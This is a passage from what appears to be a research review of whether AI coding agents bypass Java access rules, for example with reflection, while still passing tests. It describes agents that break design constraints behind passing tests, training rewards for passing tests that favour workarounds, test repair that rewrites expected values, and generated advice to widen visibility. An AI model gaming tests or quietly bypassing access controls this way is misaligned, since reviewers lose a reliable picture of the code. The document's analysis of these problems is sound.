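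Only 42 projects, or 0.9%, had tests that called private methods. There were 116 such tests, about one in every 2,000. Of these, 68 in 31 projects used Java's reflection library directly, and the other 48 used testing libraries with the same effect.

The human figure of one in 2,000 isn't directly comparable with the 14% for ChatTester and CoverUp, because the people chose what to test, while the researchers gave the tools a list of methods that included private ones. A fair comparison would give both the same list. The human figure does show that calling a private method from a test is rare in ordinary Java, so a reviewer who sees it in a pull request has good reason to ask about it.

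Programmers disagree about whether testing private methods is always wrong. Roslan and colleagues surveyed 73 developers, and 64% agreed that tests should generally call only public methods, while 30% disagreed. Supporters of the rule said that wanting to test a private method is usually a sign of a badly designed class. Opponents said that some private methods are complicated enough to need their own tests. One supporter added that testing every possible input to a private method is pointless if the calling code will never supply most of them, which is a fair objection to the `conditionC0` test.

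Some developers avoid reflection in tests by making the method less private. Roslan and colleagues found that tests directly called 15.5% of package-private methods but only 12.2% of public ones, which may mean that developers had made the package-private methods more accessible for testing. Several survey respondents said they did this. It is a milder version of the visibility changes that Congdon found, and it leaves no reflective call in the code.

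### Code smells in generated Java

Researchers have analysed far more generated production code for code smells, which are patterns that suggest a design or maintenance problem but are not themselves errors. Two large studies of Java include categories that sound relevant to access rules, but neither category measures reflection.

In *Assessing the Quality and Security of AI-Generated Code*, Sabra, Schmitt and Tyler (2025) gave 4,442 Java tasks to five models released in 2024 and 2025. They checked the resulting code with SonarQube's default set of about 550 rules. All three work for Sonar, which makes SonarQube. Code smells made up 90% to 93% of the issues, and 11% to 15% of the smells were in the category "Assignment / Field / Scope visibility".

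Despite the name, the rules in this category mostly cover problems such as pointless assignments and fields that should have been local variables. SonarQube has a rule, S3011, against using reflection to bypass access modifiers, but Sabra and colleagues don't list it under any named category. Any violations it flagged are in "Other", which holds 8% to 10% of the smells for each model. A separate count for S3011 would come closer than any existing figure to a rate for production code.

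Sabra and colleagues conclude that a model's test results have no direct correlation with the quality of its code, but their numbers look rather different when divided by the amount of code.

| Model | Tests passed | Issues found | Issues per 1,000 lines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 77% | 7,225 | 19.5 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 72% | 6,576 | 22.8 |
| GPT-4o | 70% | 5,476 | 26.1 |
| Llama 3.2 90B | 61% | 5,159 | 26.2 |
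| OpenCoder-8B | 60% | 3,903 | 32.4 |

The models that passed more tests produced more issues in total because they wrote much more code, but fewer issues per line. Sabra and colleagues emphasise a third measure, "issues per passing task", which runs from 1.45 for OpenCoder-8B to 2.11 for Claude Sonnet 4. The figures match the total number of issues in all the code divided by an estimate of how many tasks each model passed, although the paper describes them as the number of issues in code that passed its tests. Because the measure includes issues in failing programs, it can't show how many problems are hidden in code that works.

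#### Generated code and reference solutions

Paul, Zhu and Bayley (2025), in *Investigating The Smells of LLM-generated Code*, compared generated programs with solutions by textbook authors and Stack Overflow programmers. They used 1,000 Java tasks and four models from 2021 to 2023: Codex, GPT-3.5, Gemini Pro 1.0 and Falcon-7B. The generated solutions averaged 31.7 code smells each, 63% more than the 19.4 in the reference solutions.

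The decline in quality is smaller than the total suggests, because 78% of the increase comes from a single indentation rule. Violations of that rule rose from 11.1 to 20.7 per program, and an automatic formatter could fix them in a moment.

Encapsulation smells were 13% less common in the generated code. That result is also weak evidence about access rules, because 90% of the violations were of a rule that method parameters should be declared `final`. Most of the rest were for variables with the same name as a field. Paul and colleagues also report that smells more than doubled on tasks about encapsulation, but that figure includes smells of every kind, so it doesn't show that the models exposed or bypassed private data more often.

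A more basic limitation is that only 68 of the 1,000 tasks required more than one class. A program with a single class has no other class's private fields to read, so even a model with a strong tendency to use reflection would have had little opportunity to do so. The forum reviewer's case, by contrast, arose because two existing classes had to work together.

#### Newer models

All the models in these two studies are old by the standards of late 2026. *Beyond Passing Tests* (Kadam, 2026) reviewed 628 studies of ways to improve generated code and added new experiments. It found that, across thirteen current models, the more capable ones wrote more maintainable code. This agrees with Sonar's data on issues per line and suggests that the older smell counts overstate the problems in current models' code.

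Kadam measured maintainability in general, so the results don't show that newer models use less reflection. An analyzer can give a good score to a short, tidy method that uses reflection to read a private field. More capable models also take on larger jobs in existing code bases, where they run into more access rules. Kadam also cites research on AI-written commits in thousands of GitHub repositories, which found that code smells were the most common type of issue and that many of the issues remained in the latest version.

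Settling the question would require a count from changes to existing projects. Researchers could search agents' and humans' pull requests in the same projects for `setAccessible(true)` outside the test folders and compare the number of uses per change. They would then have to read each case to see whether the class already offered a suitable public method. This method would still miss visibility changes like those in Congdon's audit.

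### Architecture after projects adopt agents

If agents routinely ignored the boundaries between parts of a program, the damage might show up in its overall structure. *Mining Architectural Quality Under Agentic AI Adoption* (Larsen and Moghaddam, 2026) examined 151 open-source Java projects for such damage. The researchers identified 74 projects whose developers had started using a coding agent, based on files such as CLAUDE.md and commits that credited an AI tool as co-author. The other 77 were similar projects with no sign of agents.

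The researchers measured each project monthly from six months before adoption to six months after. They then compared changes in the projects that adopted agents with changes in the others over the same period. This method, called difference-in-differences, accounts for software's tendency to deteriorate with or without AI.

Larsen and Moghaddam counted architectural smells, which are problems in how the parts of a program depend on one another. Most were cyclic dependencies, where one part depends on a second that depends, directly or through others, on the first. The number of smells rose by 1.1% relative to the comparison projects, which is well within what chance would produce, while the amount of code grew by 12.8%. Smells per thousand lines therefore fell by 6.7%, but Larsen and Moghaddam warn against calling that an improvement, since the projects had about as many smells as before,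 in more code.

This is the best evidence here against the idea that agents quickly wreck a project's architecture. It is also more recent than the smell studies. The researchers recorded each project's tool, not its model, but 44 of the 74 projects used Claude Code, which Anthropic first released in 2025. Dependencies on less stable packages did rise by 5.8%, but the increase was no longer statistically significant once the researchers corrected for testing four kinds of smell.

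Code can get worse in its details while its architecture stays the same. Larsen and Moghaddam cite an earlier study of 806 projects that adopted Cursor, an AI code editor, in which static analysis warnings rose by 30% and code complexity by 41%. Six months is also a short time for hidden coupling to cause damage, since the class the code depends on may not change for years.

A reflection workaround would not necessarily appear in these measurements either. `Transfer` depends on `Account` whether it calls `available()` or reads `balance` by reflection, so a map of class dependencies would normally look the same in both cases. If the agent's code instead looked up `Account` from a string containing its name, a tool that maps dependencies from ordinary references could miss the link. The measured architecture could then look slightly better even though the program had gained a hidden dependency.

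## Experiments on whether agents that pass tests also respect the design

Counts of code smells and dependencies can't show whether code breaks a particular project's rules. In several experiments published in 2026, researchers gave coding agents programming tasks, ran the functional tests, and separately checked each patch (the agent's set of changes) against known design constraints. These experiments covered design rules in general, and none measured reflection.

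### Constraints taken from code review

Yu and colleagues' benchmark, SWE-Shield, contains 495 issues from six open-source projects and 1,787 constraints that came up in those projects' code reviews. Of the issues, 236 come from the Python projects Django and SymPy and belong to SWE-bench Verified, a subset of SWE-bench. The other 259 belong to SWE-bench Pro, where the human solutions change 198 lines on average, compared with 13 in the Verified set.

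To find the constraints, a language model read review comments six at a time and extracted the design suggestions. It then compared the code before and after review to check whether the contributor had adopted each suggestion. Related suggestions became a single constraint, which lists the acceptable solutions and when each applies. Annotators checked all 2,458 proposed matches between constraints and issues and rejected 27%.

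One constraint requires Django's `lock()` function to catch only `BlockingIOError`. An agent's patch caught the broader `OSError`, which would change behaviour that existing code relies on. In the Django issue about duplicate database results, reviewers chose `Exists()` over `distinct()`.

Three language models voted on whether each patch satisfied or violated each constraint, or whether the constraint didn't apply. A patch satisfied the design if at least one constraint applied and it broke none. These are the results on the Verified issues:

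| Agent and model | Passed tests | Satisfied the design | Broke a constraint | No constraint applied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lingxi v1.5, Kimi-K2 | 70% | 33% | 43% | 24% |
| Sonar Foundation Agent, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 74% | 39% | 37% | 24% |
| Live-SWE-agent, Gemini 3 Pro | 77% | 43% | 36% | 21% |

Yu and colleagues ran four models in the same agent on the Pro issues. Pass rates ranged from 13% to 43%, but design satisfaction ranged only from 39% to 50%.

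Yu and colleagues emphasise that at most half of the patches satisfied the design. This understates how well the agents did, because the remaining patches include some to which no constraint applied. Excluding those, the three agents in the table satisfied the design in 43% to 54% of cases.

The important figure for a reviewer is the share of passing patches that broke a constraint. The paper doesn't report it, because its breakdown of passing patches combines violations with cases where no constraint applied. If every patch with no applicable constraint passed its tests, then 27% to 29% of each agent's passing patches on the Verified issues broke a constraint. This is a minimum, and the true share is probably higher.

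### The relation between passing tests and respecting the design

If good programmers write code that both works and fits the design, patches that pass their tests should also break fewer design constraints. Yu and colleagues tested this with Cramér's V, which measures how strongly two yes-or-no results are associated. The chi-squared statistic compares the observed counts with those expected if the two results were unrelated. Dividing it by the number of patches and taking the square root gives V, which ranges from 0 for no association to 1 for a perfect one.

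V ranged from 0 to 0.116. It was highest for Lingxi, where 62 of the 170 passing patches (36%) satisfied the design, compared with 17 of the 72 failing ones (24%). Chance alone would produce a value at least that high about 7% of the time. At a V near 0.11, patches that pass the tests are somewhat more likely to have good design, but passing is a poor predictor of it. For Claude Sonnet 4.5 on the Pro issues, V was 0.04, with 53% of passing patches and 48% of failing ones satisfying the design.

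Yu and colleagues conclude that test results provide little information about design. That is a fair practical conclusion, but the two could still be related. Each agent produced only about 250 patches, too few to reliably detect a small difference between passing and failing patches. On the Verified issues, passing patches did better on design for all three agents.

Errors in the labels also make any real association look weaker. Two experts checked the models' verdicts on 318 patches and disagreed with 19% of them. If those disagreements were random mistakes by the judge, the true values of V would be roughly 1.6 times as high, but all would still be below 0.2. The test results contain errors too. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) reports that stronger tests exposed 345 patches that SWE-bench's original tests had wrongly passed.

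Yu and colleagues write that they excluded constraints that didn't apply, but their published values match a calculation that counts patches with no applicable constraint as failing to satisfy the design. V therefore combines patches that violated a constraint with patches to which none applied.

Studies differ on whether correctness is related to general code quality. *Benchmarking the Titans* (2026) found a correlation of 0.075 between correctness and an overall quality score across 340 solutions to small C# tasks, so correctness accounted for less than 1% of the variation in quality. *Beyond Functional Correctness* (2026) found that code that passed its tests scored higher on maintainability and had fewer maintainability warnings than code that failed.

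Passing tests may well be more closely tied to general code quality than to following design constraints. A model that misunderstands a task is likely to write code that is both wrong and messy. But even a model that understands the task perfectly can write tidy, working code that breaks a rule found only in an old review comment.

### Testing the constraint directly

He and colleagues checked constraints with tests to avoid relying on an unreliable judge. Their benchmark, SWE-Gate, has 303 repair tasks in 75 open-source Python projects. For each task, an agent took a constraint from a real code review, found a suitable place for it in another project, and inserted a bug there. It also wrote one test for the bug and another for the constraint.

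In one task, a function that exports data tables silently accepts a number type it doesn't support. The functional test checks that the repaired function raises an error. The constraint requires the error message to name the unsupported type, and the second test checks for that name.

He and colleagues kept a task only if it came with two sample repairs that both fixed the bug, one respecting the constraint and the other breaking it. The two repairs show that an agent can satisfy the constraint but won't necessarily do so by fixing the bug. The researchers also inspected every remaining task by hand.

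They ran each of four models on every task twice, once with the constraint in the instructions and once without it.

| Model | Passed, constraint withheld | Of these, broke it | Passed, constraint given | Of these, broke it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 229 | 45% | 227 | 30% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 217 | 49% | 187 | 36% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 212 | 46% | 202 | 36% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 48 | 79% | 28 | 54% |
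| All four | 706 | 49% | 644 | 34% |

When the agents were given the constraint, 221 of the 644 repairs that passed the functional tests (34%) still broke it. When the agents were not given it, 346 of 706 (49%) did.

Every task in SWE-Gate has a natural repair that fixes the bug but breaks the constraint, because He and colleagues discarded the tasks that didn't. Many changes in ordinary work have no such repair, so neither percentage is an estimate for everyday programming. The comparison between the two conditions is more useful because both used the same tasks and tests, although each model had only one attempt per task in each condition.

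Some constraints were much harder to meet than others. When a repair had to cover more cases than the one in the bug report, GPT-5.5 complied in 63% of its passing repairs and GPT-5.4-mini in 46%. When a repair had to distinguish a missing value from an empty one, the rates were 82% for GPT-5.5 and 74% for GPT-5.4-mini. A narrow, local fix often fails the first kind of constraint, He and colleagues suggest.

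### How much it helps to state the rule

Stating the constraint helped less in SWE-Shield. After agents had written a patch, Yu and colleagues gave them the relevant constraints and asked them to revise it. The share of patches with a violation fell most for Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 37.15% to 30.80%. For Gemini 2.5 Pro it fell from 39.92% to 35.27%. GPT-5 passed slightly more tests after revising, while the other models passed fewer.

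The experiments differ in ways that could explain the gap. SWE-Gate's agents had one precise constraint before they started. SWE-Shield's agents had to work out which of several options applied and then change code they had already written. Yu and colleagues describe a case in which the project already had code for finding a minimum and maximum. Even after the agent read the constraint and recognised that it should reuse that code, its revised patch still reimplemented the logic in some cases.

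Developers often give an agent many instructions at once. *ANCHOR* (Zhu, Lei and colleagues, 2026) tested how well agents follow them, using 358 tasks in eight groups of programming languages. Each task had about eight explicit constraints, modelled on instructions that developers give to agents. The best combination, Claude Opus 4.8 running in an agent called Cline, satisfied 70.1% of the individual constraints but met every requirement on the checklist in only 19.0% of tasks.

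The second figure depends heavily on the length of the checklist. An agent that satisfied each of eight constraints 70% of the time, independently, would satisfy all eight in only 6% of tasks. Many of the constraints also have little to do with design, such as those on the order of the work, the tools the agent may use, and what it must report at the end. In the main set of agents, compliance was 41% for reporting and 67% for limits on the scope of the change.

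### When more requirements make programs fail

Constraints can also make it harder to write a working program. In *Constraint decay*, Dente, Satriani and Papotti (2026) asked agents to build the same web service from scratch under increasingly strict requirements. The service handles articles, comments and user profiles through 19 operations. Because all versions had to behave identically, the same 291 automated checks could test every program.

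At the baseline level, the instructions specified only a web framework, the library on which to build the service. The researchers then added up to three requirements:

- a layered architecture, with separate directories for handling requests, business logic, data access and data structures, in which lower layers may not import from higher ones;
- a particular database, either PostgreSQL or SQLite;
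- a particular object-relational mapper (ORM), a library that translates between objects and database tables.

For the eight combinations of agent and model that passed more than half of the checks at the baseline, the pass rate fell by an average of 30 percentage points when all three requirements applied, with losses ranging from 14 to 45 points. Adding a requirement didn't always lower the pass rate. GPT-5.2 dropped from 78% to 27% with two requirements, then rose to 48% when the instructions also named an ORM.

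Requiring a database lowered scores the most, by an average of 19 points for PostgreSQL and 14 for SQLite. Requiring the layered architecture lowered them by 9, and the effect of naming an ORM was too small to distinguish from zero. The baseline instructions don't require a database, so requiring one adds a component that can go wrong. The 9-point drop for the architecture is therefore a better indication of how much following a design rule lowers an agent's score.

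Dente and colleagues also checked whether the programs had followed the requirements, and found that at most 0.7% of the constrained programs that passed their tests had not. That is far lower than the 34% in SWE-Gate, but the two experiments checked very different things. Dente and colleagues' software looked for directories, imports and characteristic pieces of text. A program that imported the required ORM and then bypassed it with handwritten database queries would have passed this check. SWE-Gate's constraints were narrower, and its tests ran the code.

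In *ANCHOR*, adding constraints barely changed how often agents completed their tasks. Across 14 combinations of agent and model, the completion rate rose by an average of 0.7 points, with individual changes ranging from a 4.1-point drop to a 4.5-point gain. Zhu and colleagues deliberately avoided constraints that would block a solution, and most of their tasks needed only small changes to existing code. Constraints seem to do the most harm to working code when they require the agent to build something more complicated.

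The failures that Dente and colleagues found are also the easier kind for a team to deal with, because the tests catch them.

### Vulnerabilities behind passing tests

Passing tests can hide security flaws as well as design violations. In *When Passing Tests Hides Vulnerabilities* (2026), Bai, Waseem and colleagues ran seven agent systems on 150 Python tasks that involved writing secure code or repairing known vulnerabilities. The 1,030 usable runs produced 252 patches that passed the functional checks but that a static analysis tool or a risk-scoring program flagged as suspicious. Manual review confirmed 170 of them as what the researchers call silent failures.

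They sorted the confirmed cases into three categories:

| Category | Cases | What went wrong | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Omission | 82 (48%) | The agent left out a necessary defence | It added a length check to a command built from user input, but kept the unsafe call that runs the command |
| Introduction | 52 (31%) | The agent added a new vulnerability | It wrote a secret key directly into login code |
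| Inadequacy | 36 (21%) | The agent added a defence that attackers could bypass | It checked file paths by comparing text, without interpreting them as paths |

In the example of omission, the tests used only harmless input, for which the unsafe call gave the right answer. The faulty `Transfer` class could pass its tests for a similar reason. The most common single problem, with 42 cases, was the agent leaving in place a dangerous call that was already in the code.

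The 170 cases make up 17% of the runs, but that isn't a general failure rate, because Bai and colleagues chose some of the tasks to find more examples of particular problems and all seven systems used GPT-4o-mini. On 26 tasks, at least three systems left the same type of vulnerability, but they shared a model and had similar instructions, so it's impossible to say why.

Some of the systems included a reviewer, a second model role that checks the first one's work. Bai and colleagues report that the reviewer rarely flagged the flaw in the confirmed cases. But those cases include only flaws that remained in the final patch, not any that the reviewer found and the system then fixed, so they can't show what share of flaws the reviewer catches.

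A study listed in Kadam's review shows a wider gap across 450 agent tasks based on 150 real vulnerabilities in seven languages. Depending on the agent, 74% to 91% of the solutions worked, but the best agent's code was both working and secure in only 25% of the tasks.

### Judges, synthetic tasks and models

The experiments differ most in how they decide whether a patch followed the rules.

| Experiment | Languages | Check on the rules | Did the agent know the rule? |
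|---|---|---|---|
| Yu and colleagues | Python, Go and others | Vote by three language models | Only when revising |
| He and colleagues | Python | Tests | In one of two conditions |
| Zhu and colleagues | Eight groups, including Java | Fixed rules and a language model | Yes |
| Dente and colleagues | Python and JavaScript | Search for imports and text patterns | Yes |
| Bai and colleagues | Python | Automatic screening, then human review | In tasks that named a known vulnerability |

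A language model can assess constraints that are hard to test, such as whether a patch should have reused existing code, but it makes mistakes. Zhu and colleagues compared their judge with five engineers and found 89% agreement. Many disagreements arose because the judge accepted partial compliance, so their results may overstate how well the agents comply. Tests are more consistent, but they can only check constraints that affect what a program does when it runs. They also need tasks built for the purpose, which is why SWE-Gate uses artificial bugs rather than real issues like those in SWE-Shield.

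The choice of model matters too. In SWE-Gate, GPT-5.5 broke the stated constraint in 30% of its passing repairs and GPT-4o-mini in 54%. The security study used only GPT-4o-mini, so its results may overstate the problem for stronger models. However, stronger models may not do better on every aspect of design. *Does the Agent's Map Match the Territory?* (2026) cites research in which more capable models tended to write more bloated and more tightly coupled code. In Kadam's experiments, by contrast, more capable models wrote more maintainable code.

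These experiments show that agents often break design rules, but not that they do so more often than people, because none gave the same tasks to human programmers. Yu and colleagues noticed that some human-written patches that projects had accepted also broke relevant constraints.

### What carries over to reflection

The results show that a passing test suite is weak evidence that an agent respected a design rule, and there is no obvious reason why access rules should be an exception. The percentages may not carry over, though. Most of the constraints in SWE-Shield are unwritten, so an agent can break one without knowing that it exists. An agent that tries to read a private field in Java gets a compiler error that identifies the problem. To continue with reflection, it has to write extra code whose only purpose is to get past the rule, so violations could be much rarer than in SWE-Shield.

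The SWE-Gate condition that states the constraint is a closer comparison, since the agent knows the rule there too. It shows that an agent can know a rule and still break it. But most of SWE-Gate's constraints concern details such as error messages and data types, which an agent can get wrong through carelessness, whereas calling `setAccessible(true)` is deliberate.

The methods would also differ in how well they detected a workaround. A SWE-Gate constraint test could catch the faulty `Transfer` class by trying the payment of 90 that it wrongly approves. If the agent instead read both private fields by reflection and subtracted the hold itself, the answer would be correct and both the functional and constraint tests would pass, even though the code now depended on those fields. A judge that read the patch could detect this dependence, but SWE-Shield would have the judge check for it only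 if a reviewer had once raised the issue in that project.

The comparison is harder still because these experiments mainly use Python, where code can read a private field without reflection. *ANCHOR* includes Java and C# but doesn't report results for access rules.

SWE-Gate's method could be adapted to measure reflection directly. Each task would use a Java class with a private field and a public method that provides what the agent needs. Two sample repairs, one calling the public method and one using reflection, would both have to pass the functional tests. The constraint check would search the agent's patch for reflective access and for changes to access modifiers, since an agent could also solve the task by making the field public. Running the same tasks with human programmers would show whether agents break the constraint more often.

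## Why a coding agent chooses a workaround

An agent might use reflection to get past an access rule for at least four reasons. It may be trying to clear a compiler error, or its training may have rewarded any code that passed tests. It may have learned from programs that use reflection, or it may lack information about the rule's purpose. These causes can combine. Most of the evidence comes from generated tests or from agents' behaviour in general, and little of it concerns reflection in production code.

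### The repair loop

When the compiler reports "balance has private access in Account", an agent has four ways to make `Transfer` compile.

| Response | Change to `Account` | Change to `Transfer` | What the agent still has to find out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Call an existing public method | None | One line | That `available()` exists and what it returns |
| Add a public method | About three lines | One line | What other classes should be able to see |
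| Widen access | One word | None | Nothing |
| Use reflection | None | Several lines | Nothing |

If the agent can edit both files, widening access is the smallest edit. But `Account` may belong to another team or come from a library. If the agent can edit only `Transfer`, it has to call an existing method or use reflection. Calling `available()` is shorter, but the agent has to read `Account` to find it. Reflection needs only the names of the field and the class, which are already in the error message. It is therefore the smallest edit the agent can make to `Transfer` from the error message alone.

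If this is the main cause, reflection should appear mostly after an access error, and mostly when the agent can't or won't edit the other class.

Some repair prompts narrow the choice further. *A Hybrid Approach for EMF Code Generation* (2025) describes a tool in which a language model completes Java classes generated from a data model and repairs compilation errors in a loop. One repair prompt contains the error "The field B.val is not visible" and an instruction to make local fixes without introducing new types, fields or methods. This rules out adding a public method to access the field, but the language model can still look for an existing one or use reflection.

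#### How often access errors occur

In *CITYWALK*, Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 write C++ tests for ten open-source projects. Of the 1,942 compilation errors they classified, 304 (16%) were invalid attempts to use a class's members. Only undefined names caused more errors (733). Their own test generator therefore prompts the model to avoid private methods and fields. If automatic fixes don't make a test compile, the generator sends the compiler's message back to the model once, then discards the test if it still fails. C++ has no counterpart to `setAccessible`, so these figures measure how often models run into access rules, not how often they resort to reflection.

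Access errors may be less common in Java. *BreakGuard* (2026) analysed 3,851 generated test files that failed to compile. Undefined symbols caused 62% of the failures and undefined packages 22%, so all other errors, including access errors, caused at most 16%.

Sending compiler errors back to the model is standard practice in test generation. *YATE* (Konstantinou, Degiovanni and colleagues, 2025) traces the practice to ChatTester, which produced 34.3% more compiling tests this way. In the earlier counts of reflective tests, ChatTester used reflection often, but HITS, which also repairs failing tests, used it rarely, so a repair loop doesn't by itself lead to heavy use of reflection.

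#### A repair rule that inserts reflection

In *Context Matters*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) describe CATGen, a Java test generator they built with an industrial partner. They began with a repair loop, but the same errors kept coming back while the cost rose. They replaced the loop with eight fixed rules that make no further model calls. One rule inserts reflective access when a test has to use a private member.

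People wrote that rule, so it isn't evidence of a model's preferences. It does show that the situation favours reflection, since engineers who had to fix an access error without changing the class under test also chose it. A test generator has a good reason to leave that class alone, but a coding agent can usually edit the whole repository. The repair loop doesn't explain why an agent would use reflection when changing one word would also clear the error.

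### Rewards for passing tests

Reinforcement learning for coding typically has a model attempt a programming task, runs tests on the result, and adjusts the model to make successful attempts more likely. If no test uses an account with a hold, the reflective `Transfer` and the version that calls `available()` get the same reward. This training favours whichever approach passes more often, whether or not it uses reflection.

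Suppose, with invented figures, that a model uses reflection in 20% of its attempts and looks for a public method in the other 80%. Reflection passes 90% of the time. The search passes only 60% of the time, because the model sometimes picks the wrong method. If training copies only the successful attempts, reflection's share rises to

0.2 × 0.9 / (0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.6) = 27%.

A second round under the same conditions raises the rate of reflection to 36%, even though nobody has rewarded reflection directly. If the public method passed more often, the same process would make reflection rarer. This account therefore predicts that reflection will increase during training on tasks where the public method is harder to get right.

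Kozyrev, Kozyrev and Podkopaev (2026) provide some indirect evidence in *Skill Issue*. They optimised an instruction file for Claude Code and left the model unchanged, so the comparison with training is only an analogy. Their tasks came from merged pull requests in three Kotlin projects. Software undid each change, and the agent had to restore the missing behaviour. The score compared a run with the file to a run without it. A run lost if it edited the test files or falsely reported success. Otherwise, passing the hidden tests decided the result, and a combination of smaller factors, such as the size of the change and the number of tool calls, broke ties.

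That score is more careful than a simple pass rate, but it does not account for access rules. A patch that changed `private` to `public` could score higher than a longer one that added a suitable method. In a preliminary trial on another project, Kozyrev and colleagues scored files by test results alone. One of the resulting files was full of fixes for the training tasks and had little advice that would apply to new ones.

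The same trial produced direct advice to remove access rules. One generated file has instructions for when the Kotlin compiler reports that something is private: find the declaration, "widen its visibility modifier" and skip broad exploration. The advice in another is to either open the declaration to the rest of its module or expose it through a method. Kozyrev and colleagues chose both files by scoring the text, not the agent's test results, so the advice gives little support to the theory about test rewards. It fits the repair loop better because it responds to a compiler error.

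Test repair can raise the pass rate without improving the program. When a generated assertion fails, YATE can replace the expected value with the value the program returned. YATE's class-level tests passed 90% of the time, compared with 51% for a plain repair loop. The share that compiled rose only from 89% with the plain loop to 95% with YATE, so most of the gain came from changing what the tests expected. This method is reasonable for recording a program's current behaviour, which is what Konstantinou and colleagues intend the tests to do. But applied to the faulty `Transfer`, it would produce a test that requires the wrong approval.

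SWE-Gate's results count against the argument about rewards. GPT-5.5 broke stated constraints less often than GPT-4o-mini, even though newer coding models have presumably had more training on tests than older ones. This suggests that any push towards workarounds from that training is weaker than the models' general improvement, but it doesn't refute the argument, because the two models differ in many other ways.

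### Examples in frameworks and tests

Models learn to program largely from existing code, and Java frameworks and tests contain plenty of reflection. Spring, a widely used Java framework, includes a helper called `ReflectionTestUtils` for setting private fields in tests.

CATGen puts that helper into the test template that a model completes. In the example Chen and colleagues give, the template uses reflection to set a private field called `restTemplate`. This is unnecessary because the class has a public constructor that accepts the same object. The field is also `final`, and JDK 26 warns about this kind of write. A model trained on many such tests could learn to use reflection routinely when setting up objects.

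If reflection is a learned habit, it should be more common in tests and Spring code than in ordinary business logic such as `Transfer`, and it should sometimes appear on the first attempt, before any compiler error. The counts of reflective tests seem to fit, but Liao and colleagues note that other tools' models write reflection because of instructions or training. Their counts can't distinguish a learned habit from an instruction in the tool's prompt.

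Working examples of one Java class reading another's private field nearly all use reflection, because direct access doesn't compile. A model trying to read a named private field would be imitating those examples rather than average Java code, so this explanation can hold even though human-written tests rarely call private methods.

A coding agent may turn to reflection only after ordinary access fails to compile. A case in *JavaBench* (2024), a test of object-oriented programming, is consistent with this. The model had to write a subclass of `Piece`, a class with a private field called `player`. It used `player` directly, which a subclass isn't allowed to do, and the code failed to compile. This is only one example, and models have improved greatly since then.

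### Missing knowledge

An agent may not know that `available()` exists, though it could find out by opening `Account`. Or it may have seen the method but not understand why a payment has to respect holds, which the code may not explain anywhere. In either case, giving the agent the missing information should reduce the number of workarounds.

#### Agents that act before reading

*SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (Do, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) measures how often agents overstep or misjudge routine programming tasks. Its benchmark has about 7,400 samples based on 115 real Python repositories. The tasks are to write a missing function, delete a file, or move, run or test a function. The researchers tested three open-source agents, each with GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen3-Coder-30B in turn, as well as Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4.5.

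The researchers checked for 11 kinds of misbehaviour. Software compared the code and files before and after each run. A language model judged from the agent's logs whether the agent had read the files it needed. On 200 sample runs, the model's judgments about file reading matched those of human annotators 96.5% of the time.

| Task | Reading failures | Changes to the target function's signature |
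|---|---|---|
| Write a function | 22–33% | 0–3.3% |
| Delete a file or move a function | 19–68% | 0–4.5% |
| Run or test a function | 51–98.5% | 0–0.5% |

The ranges cover the ten combinations of agent and model. The reading failure rates overstate how often agents missed a necessary file, because they also count agents that read files they didn't need. Do and colleagues inspected runs by hand and found that agents tended to act before they had read enough. When moving a function, for example, some missed the files that referred to it.

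Agents mostly kept public interfaces intact and rarely changed a function's signature (its name and parameters). This check covered only the function named in the task, so it wouldn't detect an agent making another class's field public. When writing a function, agents modified unrelated files in at most 3.2% of runs. That supports the assumption behind the repair loop that agents tend to stay in the file they are working on, though these tasks gave them little reason to leave it.

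Do and colleagues argue that these failures don't come from a lack of knowledge that better prompts could fix. They gave two of the agents, both running on Gemini 2.5 Flash, written rules that included inspecting the relevant files. Reading failures fell from 52% to 39% for one agent, but only from 60% to 56% for the other. Combining guidelines with special tools, some of which trace a function's references and dependencies, reduced them to 21% and 44%. The agents could have found the information without those tools but often didn't look for it. Similarly, an agent working on `Transfer` can't choose `available()` if it never opens `Account`.

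YATE's results also suggest that error messages leave out information that models need. YATE supplies constructors, method signatures and related code when a test doesn't compile. When a loop that returned only error logs replaced this step, the tests covered 48% of the program's lines instead of 61%.

#### Knowledge that nobody wrote down

Reading more files doesn't help when the reason for a boundary isn't in them. Kozyrev and colleagues asked a maintainer of koog, a Kotlin framework for AI agents, to assess two generated instruction files. The maintainer called the rules on which modules may depend on which others "very important". One file also documented for the first time that registering a new module means changing three files.

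The maintainer then compared patches for two open issues without knowing which ones the agent had written with an instruction file. The patches were broadly similar. With a file, the agent took six to eight minutes, compared with 15 and 20 without one. The comparison covered only two issues and had one reviewer, but here the extra knowledge saved time without changing the design much.

Missing knowledge explains well why `Transfer` uses the balance when it should use the available money. It explains the reflection less well, since the agent has already seen from the compiler error that the field is private.

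### Guidance from OpenAI

OpenAI's *Codex Prompting Guide* includes instructions against several kinds of workaround. It says changes should pass the build and type checks without unnecessary casts such as `as any`. In TypeScript, that cast turns off type checking for a value, so `(account as any).balance` can read a private field. The guide recommends reusing existing helper functions instead, such as `available()` in the bank example.

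It also forbids broad `try`/`catch` blocks and "success-shaped fallbacks". A reflective `Transfer` that approved every payment when it couldn't find the field would be an extreme case. OpenAI repeats these instructions in its guidance for GPT-5.3-Codex. The instructions cover casts and error handling but don't mention reflection.

OpenAI's *Best practices* recommends that users give Codex a goal, the relevant context, any constraints, and a definition of when the task is done, such as passing tests. A sample goal in OpenAI's *Prompting* includes a constraint in that definition by asking the agent to convert a project to TypeScript so that it compiles in strict mode without explicit `any` types. A Java team could similarly require that the tests pass and that the change adds no calls to `setAccessible`.

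OpenAI presumably wrote these instructions because its models sometimes did what the instructions prohibit, but the text doesn't show how often or why. There may be more than one reason, since an unnecessary cast can clear a compiler error, satisfy a test and follow a pattern from existing code all at once.

### Whether "bypass" implies intent

Programmers also use "bypass" to describe what code does, so the word doesn't necessarily mean that an agent understood a prohibition and decided to evade it. Liao and colleagues describe a test generator that uses reflection by design, and they write that reflection is required to "bypass access restrictions." CATGen's repair rule also uses reflection to bypass these restrictions, although it is a fixed rule with no intentions.

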